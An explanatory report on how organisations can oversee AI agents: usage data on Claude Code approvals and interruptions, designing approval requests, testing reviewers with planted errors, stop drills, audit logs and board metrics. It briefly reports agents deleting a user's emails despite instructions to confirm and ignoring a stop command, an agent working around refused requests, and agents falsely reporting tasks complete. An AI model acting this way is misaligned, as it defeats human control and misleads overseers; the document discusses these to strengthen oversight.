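Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters. Its main evidence is how Claude Code users' habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose over a similar range of experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving individual actions to watching the work and intervening.

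On Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper bounds, as is the overall figure of 73%.

The interruption figures are weaker evidence for safety than they appear. In Anthropic's list of reasons, people most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some stopped it because they already had what they needed. Little in the list suggests that people were preventing serious harm, and a rate per turn can't show whether they stepped in before or after any damage. Unlike an email to a supplier, software can also be tested before it is released,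 which Anthropic notes makes it unusually easy to supervise.

Critics worry that people will step in too late. Yan cites an AI safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that oversight which reacts to an agent's behaviour has structural limits, and that people should do more of the oversight before the agent runs.

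The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they have different actions in mind. Stepping in works well for a coding agent whose mistakes stay in a test copy until someone releases them, but badly for a deletion that takes a second. For most high-stakes points, the inequality above is enough to decide whether stepping in will work. If a person could not plausibly notice, decide and stop the agent in time, the organisation needs approval in advance or a firmer limit.

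Agents can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when an agent is unsure, but it offers no protection when the agent is confidently wrong, for example after believing a fraudulent email.

### Writing a request that someone can judge

IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear, rather than show the reviewer long logs. For complex work, the reviewer should be able to accept, reject or edit the agent's plan. IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk actions. Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands and any side effects in plain language.

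A good approval request from the invoice agent would show the supplier, the amount, the matching purchase order, the date the payment becomes final and the fact that the supplier's account number changed nine days ago, rather than just "Approve payment 4471?" Ordinary software, not the agent, should fill in these facts from the accounting system, because otherwise a hostile email that misled the agent could mislead the reviewer too.

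The reviewer also has to know what a refusal covers. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. The researchers recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If a manager rejects an $18,000 payment, the agent should not be able to schedule four payments of $4,500 instead.

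### Testing the oversight

IMDA recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes (the override rate). A very low override rate may mean reviewers approve everything, and very short response times may mean they aren't reading the proposals. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

Both measures need interpretation. If only one in 200 of the agent's large payments is wrong, a perfect reviewer with 60 requests a month would reject none in most months. Response times are more informative when the organisation knows how long a proper check takes. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. If Osei's reviewer also spent eight seconds on a check that should take three minutes, Osei could tell from the response time alone that something was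 wrong.

Osei could test reviewers directly by adding two false invoices a month to the approval queue, with errors such as duplicates, wrong amounts and newly changed accounts. The payment software would recognise these invoices and refuse to pay them, even if a reviewer approved them. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when. If they caught 12 of the first 20, the catch rate would be 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Even that wide range would rule out the assumption that a person catches nearly everything.

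Even a diligent reviewer can produce a disappointing result. The manufacturer could send fewer requests, rotate reviewers, improve the wording or replace the approval with a cap. Retraining the reviewer to read the same stream of prompts is less likely to help, since Anthropic's testers got worse as the prompts accumulated.

Stop drills test whether staff can halt an agent. For the invoice agent, someone would raise an unannounced alarm, preferably late on a Thursday, the day before payments go out. They would record when staff noticed the alarm, when the agent took its last action and when staff finished cancelling its pending payments. Suppose the IT service desk disables the agent's account in four minutes, but the only clerk who can cancel payments has gone home. Friday's payments would still go out, and a drill that ended when the account was disabled would miss the problem.

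### Logs and the power to stop

An investigator needs a record of the oversight as well as of the agent. Nannini and colleagues want an unbroken trail from the proposed action, through the risk assessment and the person's decision, to the outcome. For each approval, the log should hold:

- what the agent proposed, and which rule required approval;
- exactly what the reviewer saw, and when;
- who decided, what they decided and any reason they gave;
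- what then happened in the system that the action affected.

The log should take the outcome of each task from the affected system, because agents sometimes report a task as complete when it isn't. It should also include requests that the software refused. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of the practitioners who responded wanted persistent records of this kind. Because the logs also record how individual employees work, the organisation should tell reviewers what it measures and why.

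Many people should be able to pause an agent, but restarting it should be limited to a few. An unnecessary pause usually causes some delay, while an employee who hesitates to pause the agent could allow much greater harm. Any accounts payable clerk could pause the invoice agent, for example, but only Osei or her deputy could restart it, after recording the cause. The pause has to work through software the agent can't change. It should also come in stages, because an abrupt stop can leave a batch half finished. Staff might first block new payments, then all changes to records, and disable the account only if that isn't enough.

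*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act similarly requires someone to be able to override and stop a high-risk system, but doesn't require a person to be present. The organisation using the system must give this job to competent, trained staff with enough authority. An overseer without that authority may become what Nannini and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Fink, call a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

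### What a board should see

Directors can't read logs, and they would probably give a long report as little attention as an approver gives the fiftieth permission prompt. Five numbers would cover most of what they need. The manufacturer's values below are invented.

| Figure | Latest value | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| **High-stakes agents without a current owner or a recent review** | 2 of 11 | Nobody is answering for these agents |
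| **Most that one faulty agent could lose before staff stop it** | $400,000 | Directors can compare it with what the company could bear |
| **Planted errors that reviewers caught** | 12 of 20 | Shows whether approval works |
| **Time to stop an agent and cancel its pending actions** | 15 hours | The last drill ran overnight |
| **Serious incidents and near misses this quarter** | 1 | Tests the other four figures against events |

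The figures are most useful together because the $400,000 assumes that staff detect a fault and stop the agent within two days. If planted errors showed that this took five days, the possible loss would be $1 million, and the board would have to accept that figure or ask for a lower cap. The board should also see one sentence on the worst remaining outcome for people and one on the worst for the company's legal duties.

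The number of approvals is the easiest figure to collect but a poor one to report. It rises when an agent does more work or managers add more approval prompts, and either can make each review less careful.
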